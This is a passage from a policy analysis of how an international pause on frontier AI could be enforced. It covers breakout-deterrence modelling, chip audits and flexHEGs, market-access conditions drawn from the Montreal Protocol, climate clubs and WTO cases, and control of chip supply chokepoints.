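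A detection standard that suits the start of a pause can therefore fail later. If inspectors commit to finding any breakout within a year, they meet the standard when they find one ten months after it began. But if that breakout began at month 12 of the pause, the follower overtook the leader more than a month before the inspectors found it.

How long a pause can last matters because shorter pauses remove less of the danger. In Gan's simulations, a full-speed race has an 80% chance of ending in global catastrophe. A mutual pause with continued safety research lowers that chance to 27% if it lasts 12 months, 7% if it lasts 24, and 2.3% if it lasts 36. These figures assume that the danger from both countries ends when one of them reaches the top of the scale. If the other country keeps developing AI, the chance of catastrophe is still 79% with a 24-month pause.

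### How much monitoring deters, and who will pay for it

In the model, monitors have some chance each month of finding a secret programme. If they find it within the window, the other country restarts and the violator gets the value of a mutual race, 1.0. If they don't, the violator gets the full value of a breakout, 3.2. Complying is worth 2.5. A successful breakout is therefore worth 0.7 more than complying, and timely detection reduces the violator's value by 2.2. Breaking out stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches 0.7/2.2, or 32%. The same fraction set the minimum patience for permanent punishment earlier, but there it measured how much a government cares about the next round.

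Slow monitoring is enough to deter a breakout at the start of the pause. Monitors who would take 31 months on average to find a secret programme have a 32% chance of finding it within 12 months. But they need to be faster as the window shrinks, and faster monitoring costs more. Gan assumes that monitoring costs each country 27 times the expected number of findings per month. Each country will pay at most 1.5, the difference between its payoffs from restraint and from a race.

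| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Average time to a finding that deters (months) | Value of restraint after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 27 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 | 0.70 |

Racing without an agreement is worth 1.0, so both countries would refuse to pay for enough monitoring at month 24. Deterrence costs as much as the countries gain from restraint when the follower needs 6.9 months to catch up. The follower's catch-up time falls to this critical window at month 18.9.

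With a 32% chance of detection, a government that tried a breakout anyway would have a 68% chance of success. Deterrence makes cheating a bad bet, but it gives the other side little protection if a rival cheats. Cutting the success rate to 10% at the start of the pause would take about six times as much monitoring, at a cost of 5.2, which is more than restraint is worth. Even if both countries spent their whole gain from restraint on monitoring, 51% of breakouts would succeed. A defence ministry that plans for what a rival could do, whatever the rival's incentives, would find this hard to accept.

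### Which assumptions carry the result

Gan assumed the monitoring cost as well as the payoffs, and varies many of the model's inputs.

| Change from the baseline | Last month in which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
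| Full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months | 19.1 |
| Diffusion supplies 41% of the follower's initial progress | 2.5 |
| Follower has the leader's compute and relies on its own research | Never holds |
| Leader expects 60% of control after a race, instead of half | 2.9 |
| Both sides do the same safety research, under verification | 25.5 |

Of the factors an agreement could change, the monitoring cost matters most, but nobody has measured it. At half the baseline cost, restraint lasts until month 31.8 of the planned 36-month pause, too late for a breakout to succeed before the scheduled restart. Above 1.7 times the baseline, the agreement never starts.

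The similarity of the two countries matters as much. In Gan's model, a follower that starts six months behind initially needs 12 months to catch up, but only 4.4 months if it has equal compute. Deterring it then takes about 2.7 times the baseline monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring could still make deterrence work, because it shortens the critical window to 3.4 months. If the two countries start level, a breakout puts the violator ahead at once, and whether the agreement holds depends on how long a lead is decisive. It never holds if a six-month lead is enough, and it holds until month 12.4 if the violator needs a 12-month lead.

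Doubling the value that both governments place on control, from 4 to 8, moves the last month of restraint from 18.9 to about 11. Doubling it again moves that month back to about 17, because each country keeps half of the control under a pause and would risk losing that half in a dangerous race. The agreement fails from the start, however, if sole control is worth 4.9 while a half share is still worth only 2. So Gan's result holds only if neither government values dominance at more than about two and a half times an equal share, and a determined major power may well value it more.

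Gan's payoffs also imply that the technology is much safer than it is in his simulations. With the simulated risks, the leader's threat to restart is not credible at first. Safety research during the pause gradually raises the chance of surviving a race, so the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, and the agreement holds from then until month 10.4. If the risk from unrestrained development is 25% instead of 75%, the threat is credible immediately, but restraint brings so little benefit that the agreement holds for only the first few days.

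In the model, a country loses its strategic position if it is overtaken during the pause. In the baseline simulation, a follower that breaks out on the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule at month 36 and still reaches the top of the scale first, at month 39.6. A breakout is decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead before then. The model also assumes that monitors never raise a false alarm.

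The window still shrinks under all of these changes, because compute grows while the gap stays fixed. The dates shift, though, and 18.9 months is not an estimate of how long a real treaty would last.

### Plan A's five-year pause

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is the most detailed proposal for such a pause. It recommends a scenario called Plan A, and its six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and they pause AI at the level of top human experts from 2035 to 2040. Each country declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and companies train models only in audited clusters. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explained that at least 98.5% of China's chips would be in these "white sites", so that the United States would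 see a large defection. The verification technology would take one to two years to develop, according to the summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026).

Gan offers his model as a test that Plan A must pass, though his dates do not apply to it directly. His pause starts at the bottom of the capability scale, while Plan A's starts at the top, where the same compute produces ten times as much research progress. Plan A's pause would also last 60 months, far beyond 18.9 months.

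His formula for rivals of equal capability can still show what the chip audits would buy. Suppose that a breakout is decisive once it covers the ground that a year of full-speed development would have covered at the start of the pause. If research capacity doubles every year, the window *d* months into the pause is

12 × log₂(1 + 2^(−*d*/12) / *h*) months

where *h* is the secret programme's research capacity as a share of a full-speed national programme's. If a country hides 1.5% of its chips and uses them all for research, *h* is about 0.17, because of the assumption that a quarter of the compute gives half the pace.

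| Chips available to the secret programme | Window at the start (months) | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the country's chips | 12 | 3.9 | 0.5 |
| 1.5% of its chips, including 1.5% of new ones | 33 | 15 | 2.9 |
| 1.5% of the chips it had at the start | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Without audits, the window would shrink to about two weeks by 2040. With audits that miss a constant 1.5%, it would stay above Gan's critical 6.9 months until about month 43, assuming that hidden sites are no harder to find than open ones. If the hidden stock could not grow, the window would never close. Plan A therefore depends more on keeping new chips out of the hidden stock than on finding every old one. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, also judges that tracking new production would be considerably easier than tracing chips already sold, because a few factories make nearly all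 advanced AI chips.

Better algorithms could undo this. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, it would take between one and four years for 1.5% of the chips to do what all of them could do at the start. Plan A tries to slow algorithmic progress too, but it requires companies to publish their research, which would speed up diffusion. In Gan's simulations, halving diffusion adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time, so openness would leave less time to respond even if it makes cheating easier to spot.

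Commenters on the plan disagree about how much this matters. One, replying to the AI Futures Project's announcement, wanted American and Chinese officials to sit in each other's laboratories and keep new methods secret from everyone else. Another replied that both governments would then know of any very efficient algorithm and could secretly run it. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a reader asked whether a covert project could win by finding an architecture that needs far less compute, and was told that such jumps have been rare. They have been, but automated research might make them more common. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) propose banning dangerous research outright. They think their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that advances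 in AI could weaken it.

Plan A relies on more than a timely restart. In the interview summarized in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo explained that if the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the other's newest chips with kill switches, or the chips would be in third countries. He argued that a covert project could not keep pace with what remained. This form of denial lowers the value of a breakout, however late it is discovered. But the kill switches would require each government to let its rival hold a switch that could destroy its economy's most important machines. A government that expected its rival to misuse the switch might refuse to join, or might secretly try to disable it, which would look like preparation for a breakout.

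Plan A's creators don't expect it to happen. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that they individually give it a 3–15% chance, and estimate about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. In their introduction to the interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) gave a range of 5–20% for Plan A or something like it. Friedman objects that a scenario meant to test a policy cannot assume the political change the policy needs.

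### Giving the first defector less of a head start

In *Part III*, the last of three reports on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider building the monitoring into the chips. A flexHEG is a security processor attached to an AI chip that can produce verifiable claims about what the chip has done or will do. They assume that once others can detect a violation, retaliation can deter it. Whether it does depends on how much the first country to defect gains before the others respond, which depends on how the chips are configured.

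In a verification-based agreement, the chips report what they run. A country that defects can immediately use every chip it owns, but the other countries can also restart immediately, so its head start is the time they take to notice and act. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block forbidden work, so a defector must first break those restrictions. Aarne and Petrie argue that agreements could be stable under reasonable assumptions.

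Locks on chips can help or hurt the countries that comply, depending on how quickly those countries can lift them. If a defector needs three months to break its locks and its tampering is visible from the first day, countries that can lift their own locks in a week gain almost three months. If they need four months to agree on lifting them, the defector gains a month. An agreement with locks therefore needs a quick, lawful way to release them that the violator cannot veto. In Gan's baseline, every month of delay in restarting shortens the agreement by about four months.

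Aarne and Petrie also propose physically examining a random sample of finished chips, perhaps one in a thousand. They calculate that this check would have a 63% chance of catching a country that slipped 1,000 compromised chips into production. By the same formula, the chance would be 32% for about 380 chips, which is enough to deter in Gan's model. A secret training run would be far more likely to be caught, since Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 processors.

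Chip-level monitoring is much better suited to enforcing a ban on new training than to controlling a dangerous model that already exists, because that model could be stolen. Aarne and Petrie note that getting a powerful model out of the protected system might take only one compromised device, which the sample would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of catching. Barnett points out that the stolen model could then run on a few processors.

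### If the game ends when someone wins

Tit-for-tat deters violations through the threat of retaliation in later rounds. But if the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the others, they might have no later round in which to retaliate. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe this change as a move from anarchy, in which no state stands above the others, to hierarchy. The threat of retaliating only after that move would not deter a violator.

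The objection holds for late responses, but Gan's model shows that deterrence doesn't need a later round. Countries in the model play once, and nobody can punish a breakout that has succeeded. The chance that the race resumes before a violator has won is what deters it. In a repeated game, a government that cares enough about the future can make up for slow detection, but patience doesn't help here because a discovery after the window closes is useless.

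It is also uncertain that anyone would win so completely. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against an adversary with superintelligence. They also cite others who think espionage would soon erode any lead. Sceptics add that new ideas still have to go through procurement and production. If a lead lasts a year or two, the others can still respond after a breakout, and the situation becomes an ordinary repeated game again. This deters a breakout only if the government considering one believes the others could respond. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so belief in a final victory may for now be stronger in Washington.

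A country that discovered a breakout too late to catch up might use force. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would reliably stop a rival's programme, and find it hard to imagine the United States or China bombing the other's data centres over activity that looks harmless. They add that a state might still risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI was visibly improving itself. A government planning a breakout could not rule this out, though it would also be trying to hide the improvement.

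Even a breakout that monitors catch in time may be impossible to reverse. When the Soviet Union dismantled its Krasnoyarsk radar, the Americans could watch the building come down. But an AI model is a file, and the largest open ones take up about a terabyte. Barnett argues that a country could probably never prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. A violator that wanted to return to the agreement would still be suspected of keeping its new model, and the others would have to monitor every cluster able to run it. They might decide to race instead. This makes win-stay, lose-shift and tit-for-tat with an agreed return to restraint harder to apply than their thresholds suggest.

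The governments in Gan's model also know how long their window is. Barnett thinks real governments may be unable to tell when they are about to pass the point of no return, and recommends erring on the side of caution. For a government watching a rival during a pause, caution means restarting before it is sure the rival has cheated. If the rival hasn't cheated, restarting would end a pause that both countries were keeping.

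## Market access as a reward for joining and a penalty for staying out

Most countries have no company that can train a frontier model, so they could not respond to a breakout by racing. But many have customers that AI companies want. Under market-access conditionality, a state lets firms or countries sell into its market only if they accept an agreement's rules.

Aviation already works this way. The US regulator rates how well each foreign government supervises its airlines, and airlines from a country that fails cannot add routes to the United States. India failed in January 2014, hired more inspectors, and passed again in April 2015.

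A market-access rule applies from the first day to everyone who has not met its conditions, including countries that have promised nothing. Nobody has to agree on a response after a violation, whereas a government has to decide each time whether to impose a sanction for a particular act. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023), a technical note for the negotiations on a plastics treaty, gives two reasons to write such rules into a treaty. They encourage outsiders to ratify, and they stop outsiders from benefiting from other countries' restraint while making no effort themselves.

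### The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-parties

The 1987 Montreal Protocol phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its members may not trade these chemicals, or products containing them, with non-members. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, the economist Barrett (2008) calls this ban the treaty's main incentive to join and comply.

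The Montreal Protocol's threat to ban trade with non-members was credible because members gained by carrying it out. If only some countries stop making CFCs, production moves to the others, which economists call leakage. A ban on imports from non-members prevents that, so the members' own chemical companies had reason to want it enforced. Each new member also left outsiders with one less customer and one less supplier. The treaty could not enter into force until at least 11 states with two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it, so outsiders faced exclusion from most of the world market from the start. Barrett writes that members never had to impose the ban, because the threat was enough. By 2009 every UN member had ratified the treaty.

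Other incentives also mattered, and trade's contribution is hard to measure. China and India joined only after members agreed in 1990 to pay developing countries' compliance costs, through a fund that had received $2.27 billion by July 2007. *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2022) found that trade liberalization was associated with faster ratification of the treaty's later amendments. This fits Barrett's account but doesn't show that trade caused the ratifications.

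The treaty's hardest compliance case was Russia, which admitted in 1995 that it would miss the deadline for ending CFC production. The other members restricted its exports of the chemicals, foreign donors paid to close the factories, and production stopped by the end of 2000.

Barrett lists conditions that made this unusually easy. Ozone loss harmed every country, mainly through skin cancer, and replacing the chemicals cost little by comparison. The companies that made CFCs were best placed to make the replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market when it closed the old one. An AI company ordered to stop training larger models has no equivalent product to sell instead.

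Violations of the CFC ban were also easier to detect than a forbidden training run would be, because CFCs leave a trace in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported that the air contained more of one banned CFC than legal sources could explain, and others later traced much of it to eastern China.

### Climate clubs

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) applies a blunter version of the idea to climate change. Club members agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and put a uniform tariff on everything they import from non-members. In the model, without penalties on outsiders, the only stable groups of countries are those that cut emissions very little. With small tariffs, a large group stays together and makes deep cuts. According to Peterson's summary, *Climate Club*, a 4% tariff would attract high participation at carbon prices up to $50 a ton, and a higher price would need cheaper technology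 first.

A simple calculation shows how the incentive works. Suppose joining would cost a country 0.3% of its GDP a year, its exports equal 20% of GDP, and its exporters absorb half of any tariff. If every customer belonged to a club with a 4% tariff, staying out would cost the country

0.5 × 4% × 20% = 0.4% of GDP

and it would join. If members bought only half of its exports, staying out would cost 0.2% and it would not. The switch comes when members buy three-quarters of its exports. A club can therefore stall while it is small and grow quickly once it is large, which is why Montreal's two-thirds rule was useful.

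Persuading a country with a large home market to join takes a higher tariff. American goods exports are about 7% of GDP, so under the same assumptions the tariff would have to reach 8.6% before the United States joined, even if every other country were already a member.

Nordhaus also assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, and proposed changing trade law to forbid it. Barrett doubts that retaliation is so easily avoided. He argues that a tariff that looks like a few countries punishing the rest could start a trade war, and that threats of more severe penalties are usually less credible. Penalties can also lead members to weaken the agreement so that they never face punishment. Bourany (2024) finds that a club can attract more countries only by lowering its carbon tax. An AI club that wanted both the United States and China as members might similarly have to set a training cap so high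 that it constrained neither.

Nobody has built Nordhaus's club. The nearest thing is the EU's carbon border charge, which since January 2026 has made importers liable for the carbon emitted in producing steel, cement and a few other goods. It offsets leakage but does not penalize a country for its overall policy.

*A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) proposes a version that current trade law would allow. Its tariffs would apply to non-members and to members that break their promises. If only non-members faced tariffs, as Barrett points out, a state could join and then ignore the rules. Poorer countries with low emissions could get lower tariffs and a later deadline, while the largest emitters would get no concessions.

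The climate models don't account for the lasting lead a country might gain by staying outside an AI agreement. A country outside a climate club saves only the modest yearly cost of cutting emissions. If unrestrained AI development were worth 2% of GDP a year, the country in the example would need to face a 20% tariff from all its customers to offset that gain, and the United States would need to face one of 57%. A tariff that high would stop much of the trade, so the calculation would no longer hold.

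### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the most developed proposal for AI, an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions, meaning countries or other territories with their own regulators. To be certified, a government would have to adopt minimum safety standards in law and show that it could enforce them. One version would require licences for models trained with more than about 10²⁴ computing operations, companies that use large amounts of compute, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.

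Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified jurisdiction, and could also refuse to export AI inputs to it. They would write these rules into domestic law. In a stricter version, a country would need these laws to be certified and would lose its certificate if it failed to enforce them.

Trager and colleagues argue that automatic trade penalties reverse the usual enforcement problem. Normally, governments must work together to punish a violator, and each would rather leave the cost to the others. When the penalty is automatic, they would have to work together to avoid it. This raises one part of the deterrence condition, the chance that the others act once they detect a violation. But linking market access to the rules could also spread a collapse. If a key market left, others might drop their own rules to keep trading with it, and Trager and colleagues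 think the departure of a few key markets might be enough to start this.

The precedents are aviation, shipping and the Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. The share of countries complying with the task force's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, though Trager and colleagues warn that trends in money laundering itself are hard to measure. These regimes also serve goals most governments already have, such as preventing plane crashes, so a major power would have much less to gain by leaving them than by leaving a cap on frontier AI.

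The import rule would be hard to enforce, and Montreal's negotiators faced a similar problem. They had planned to ban products made using CFCs even if the products contained none, but experts judged this impracticable and members never adopted it. Likewise, a customs officer could not tell by inspecting a car whether an uncertified model had helped design it. As more companies use AI, the rule would either require officials to trace the software behind almost every product or become a general ban on goods from uncertified countries. A general tariff like Nordhaus's would avoid the tracing, but it would hurt companies that had never used AI.

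Few countries could meet strict entry rules today. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for controlling how AI is deployed, or for reporting incidents. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, including the EU. It found that only 22% of their provisions were in binding law, and that none of the jurisdictions outside the EU had a binding requirement for developers to evaluate their models. A club that set strict entry rules from the start would therefore begin with few members, when outsiders have the least reason to join.

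To help countries over this hurdle, Trager and colleagues propose that the organization monitor companies for governments that lack the staff, and that safe AI technology be shared with members. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) offers some support for such rewards. In its model of an AI race, penalizing unsafe developers can slow progress even where speed would have been better for everyone, while rewarding safe developers avoids this problem.

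### The EU AI Act as a condition of entry

The European Union already has a law of this kind for AI, though it applies to companies regardless of what their governments do. Developers anywhere in the world that offer a general-purpose model in the EU must document the model and adopt a copyright policy. Developers of the most capable models must also test for serious risks, reduce them, and report serious incidents. The EU presumes that a model is in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

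The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, run its own evaluation of a model, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For a company that earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU, losing that market for a year would cost nearly seven times the maximum fine. The Commission has had the power to remove a model for less than four months and does not appear to have used it.

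It is uncertain whether the law will change models outside Europe. When the EU tightened its data-protection rules, many companies rebuilt their systems to comply and then used those systems everywhere. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that AI is different, because a company can sell the same model everywhere and write the extra documentation only for European customers, unless the rules require changes to the model itself. They also cite a reply that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for these models do apply to the model itself, so companies that signed the code would find it cheaper to meet one standard worldwide.

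A company can also decide that releasing a product in Europe isn't worth the trouble. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a version of its Llama model that could process images, saying that the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. The American government also objects to the EU's digital rules in general, and in August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital laws he said discriminated against American technology companies. An EU order to withdraw a leading American model would probably test whether the EU was willing to face such tariffs.

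### How members enforce the rules of the WTO

The World Trade Organization (WTO) is the longest-running example of states using access to their own markets to enforce an agreement. A member that thinks another has broken the rules can bring a case before a panel. If it wins and the loser doesn't comply, it may ask for permission to retaliate, which is granted unless every member, including the winner, agrees to refuse it. Arbitrators decide how much trade the retaliation may cover, and the winning member imposes it, not the WTO.

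The process worked against the United States in 2003. Barrett describes how the European Union won a case against American steel tariffs and prepared to impose its own on products chosen to hurt people whose votes President George W. Bush needed. These included citrus fruit from Florida, a closely fought state in the coming presidential election. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. The trade at stake was small for an economy of that size, but he was unwilling to risk losing Florida to keep the steel tariffs.

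Trade retaliation failed for Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country of about 100,000 people with a large online gambling industry. In 2003 it challenged American laws that shut its gambling companies out of the US market, and it won the case at the World Trade Organization. In 2007 arbitrators limited its retaliation to $21 million a year, far less than the $3.4 billion it had requested. Antigua could hardly hurt the United States by taxing American goods that its own people needed, so the arbitrators let it suspend protection for American copyrights and other intellectual property instead. It received final authorization in 2013 but never used it, and the United States kept its restrictions.

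Brazil challenged American cotton subsidies at the World Trade Organization in 2002 and won, and in 2009 arbitrators allowed it to retaliate. For 2010, the retaliation could cover about $830 million of trade, including some American intellectual property. Weeks before the measures were due to start, the United States offered to pay $147 million a year to a Brazilian cotton fund while the subsidies continued. A final payment of $300 million settled the case in 2014, after Congress had changed the subsidy programme. Brazil's threat was credible enough to win compensation, but the dispute lasted twelve years, and for part of that time the United States in effect paid to keep breaking the rules.

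The retaliation in these cases could only match continuing harm, not harm done before the ruling. The steel tariffs lasted about 20 months, and the United States faced no penalty for that period. In Gan's model, a follower that breaks out at the start of a pause overtakes the leader in 12 months, so the same procedure would authorize a response after the follower had taken the lead.

Another difference, according to Barrett, is that countries exchange trade concessions in pairs, so an injured country can take back roughly what it lost. A breach of an AI agreement would endanger everyone at once, and each member could hope that others would take on the burden of punishing it. Trager and colleagues want to prevent this free-riding by making enforcement a condition of certification.

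The WTO's system for settling disputes has also weakened. The United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals court, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. The court now has no judges, so a country that loses a case can keep the ruling from taking legal effect by appealing it.

### Would trade law allow a ban on uncertified AI?

WTO rules let members restrict trade when this is necessary to protect life or health, as long as the restriction doesn't discriminate unjustifiably. To decide whether a restriction is necessary, panels weigh the importance of the goal, how much the measure contributes to it, how far it restricts trade, and whether a milder alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues expect trade restrictions under an AI regime based on agreed international standards to meet these conditions if the regime actually reduces AI risks.

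The closest precedent suggests that the details of a trade restriction would matter. The United States banned shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's appeals court accepted the aim but ruled against the way the ban was applied. The United States had demanded that other countries copy its own programme, negotiated seriously with only some of them, and turned away shrimp from uncertified countries even if it was caught with turtle-safe nets. After the United States agreed to accept different programmes that worked equally well, the court upheld the revised ban in 2001.

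An AI regime could meet most of these objections by offering every country the same negotiations and accepting different laws that have the same effect. But it would still exclude safe models from uncertified countries, and that exclusion would be the easiest part to challenge.

Governments could also use the security exception, which covers any action a member "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". For most trade, the exception applies only in war or another emergency in international relations. In a 2019 case about Russian limits on Ukrainian goods in transit, a WTO panel ruled that it could check whether such an emergency existed, and found that one did. In 2022 another panel found that no such emergency justified the American steel and aluminium tariffs of 2018. The United States rejected the ruling, maintained that only the country concerned can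 judge its own security, and appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members to hear the case.

An AI agreement could avoid the problem among its members by having them waive the right to challenge its trade rules, but non-members would keep that right. A major power that disliked the rules would be more likely to retaliate than to wait for a panel to rule.

### Closing markets to the United States or China

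*The US Gains from Trade* (Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare, 2018) reviews estimates of what the United States would lose if it stopped all foreign trade, which range from 2% to 8% of GDP. That is roughly the most that any market-access rule could cost the country, and a real rule would cost much less because some trade would continue. A government that expected unrestrained AI to add one percentage point to annual growth would expect the economy to be about 10% larger after a decade than it would otherwise be. It could lose all foreign trade and still think itself better off.

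The 1989 Basel Convention bars its members from trading hazardous waste with non-members unless they have a separate agreement with equivalent protection. The United States has never ratified the convention, but it made such agreements with Canada and Mexico and takes part in one among OECD countries, so it kept much of the trade without joining. *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla* (Shepherd, 2014) suggested that rules like the Montreal Protocol's, which also restrict trade with non-members, could bring the United States into the next climate agreement, but Basel's rule has not brought it into that convention. An AI club would face pressure to write the same exception for the country that makes the models its companies use.

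That dependence is the greatest weakness of a club without the United States. When Montreal's members threatened to stop buying CFCs from outsiders, they could make their own or buy from one another. Schwab and colleagues note that companies in the United States and China build most of the leading models. A club that excluded both countries would deny its own companies the best AI available, and the further ahead those models were, the more its companies would lose. Members might accept that loss if they believed a model was dangerous, but they would find it harder to accept if the model was safe and was excluded only because its government had not complied.

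China's exports were about 19% of its GDP in 2024, a larger share than in the United States. The EU bought 14% of those exports, and the EU and the United States together bought 29%. Under the assumptions used for the climate club, a 20% tariff would cost China about 0.55% of GDP a year if both imposed it, and about 0.27% if only the EU did. China can also redirect some of the trade. In 2025 its exports to the United States fell by about a fifth, but its total exports rose by more than 5%.

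The United States and China could put little pressure on each other by closing their markets to each other's AI services, because there is little such trade to cut off. China blocks ChatGPT, and OpenAI cut off developers in China from its models in 2024. American and Chinese AI companies compete for customers in other countries, so any leverage from market access would come from those countries and from trade in ordinary goods.

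Market access might still influence a major power when the gain from cheating is small, as it was with steel. It could also give AI companies with large foreign sales a reason to lobby their own government to join an agreement, or to follow its rules themselves. This would matter most in the United States, where private companies do most of the frontier work and earn money abroad. A government that considered AI vital to its security could overrule these companies.

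### Services that cross borders without customs

Members of the Montreal Protocol could stop a refrigerator at a port, but a chatbot reaches its users as data. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools that get around internet blocks rose. The order still led OpenAI to add privacy notices and age checks, and Italy let ChatGPT return within a month.

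In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek instead told the same authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Italy ordered a block, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. The order mattered less to DeepSeek because it had no office in Italy and offered its service free.

Regulators can reach paying customers more easily. The American restrictions that Antigua challenged relied partly on a 2006 law that barred banks and card companies from processing payments to illegal gambling sites. PartyGaming, one of the largest online poker companies, left the US market within days of the law's signing. A similar rule for AI would affect large companies most, because they need contracts and invoices and answer to their own regulators. It would do little about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers, including several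 leading Chinese companies, have already given up most of the revenue that a ban would threaten. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have members ban AI services from non-members, and that ban would have the same limits.

### Military and internal use

A model that never reaches a customer can escape these rules. The EU AI Act doesn't cover AI used only for military, defence or national-security purposes. It also generally exempts models that a company uses only internally, unless they affect people's rights in the EU. A developer could therefore train a model far more capable than anything on sale, use it to speed up its own research, and keep full access to the European market for its older products.

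Certifying countries would work better here, because the licences that Trager and colleagues propose would cover large training runs and data centres whether or not the company sold the result. A government that let a company train in secret would risk losing the certificate that all its AI exports depended on. However, the country would lose trade only after other members discovered the training.

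The regime that Trager and colleagues propose does not cover military AI. They count AI as civilian unless a government directly controls its development for sensitive work, such as defence or spying. They argue that arms control for these uses will be slower and harder, and that civilian rules are achievable now. But this definition lets a government remove a project from the regime by taking it over, and a state planning a breakout would have a strong reason to do so. Closing foreign markets would not hurt the project, because it would have no sales abroad. It would still need chips, which Trager and colleagues propose that members also withhold from uncertified countries.

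## Making access to AI chips conditional on restraint

Chip-access conditionality means supplying AI chips, the machines that make them, or rented computing power only to those who accept and follow an agreement's rules. Unlike market-access rules, it can affect military and internal projects, as long as the target cannot make enough chips for itself.

### Where the supply chain narrows

A company such as Nvidia designs an AI chip, and a contract manufacturer prints the design onto silicon. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which draw circuits with light of a very short wavelength. The chip also needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it, because ordinary memory supplies data too slowly, and an advanced packaging plant joins the chip and the memory. Most of these steps are chokepoints, meaning so few suppliers control them that they can deny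 the product to others.

| Step | Main suppliers | Home state | Share of world supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, then Google, Amazon and AMD | United States | Nvidia has more than half |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | Almost all |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | Most, with no rival of similar scale |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea (first two), United States | Nearly all between them; SK Hynix had more than half in 2025 |
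| EUV lithography | ASML | Netherlands | All |

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think that the states that control the manufacturing steps could halt production of new AI chips altogether if they had to, and that nobody could build a frontier chip factory in secret today because it would be too large and complex. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three manufacturers, while each item that the main nuclear exporters jointly control has between 6 and 59. Fewer than one in 400,000 chips is a state-of-the-art AI chip, so controls could leave ordinary electronics alone.

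The United States controls only part of this chain directly and reaches the rest through its alliances and through rules covering goods made abroad with American technology. A rule that took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen extends US control further over manufacturing. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule requires chipmakers and packaging firms anywhere to get a licence before handing over certain advanced chips if Washington has not cleared the designer.

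The chokepoints also differ in how quickly they take effect. A country that can't buy EUV machines can keep running its existing factories, so the loss takes years to show. Those factories need regular maintenance, though, so cutting off servicing could have an effect sooner. The Match Act, a bill before Congress, would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict both the sale and servicing of advanced tools in China.

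### Denial and conditional supply

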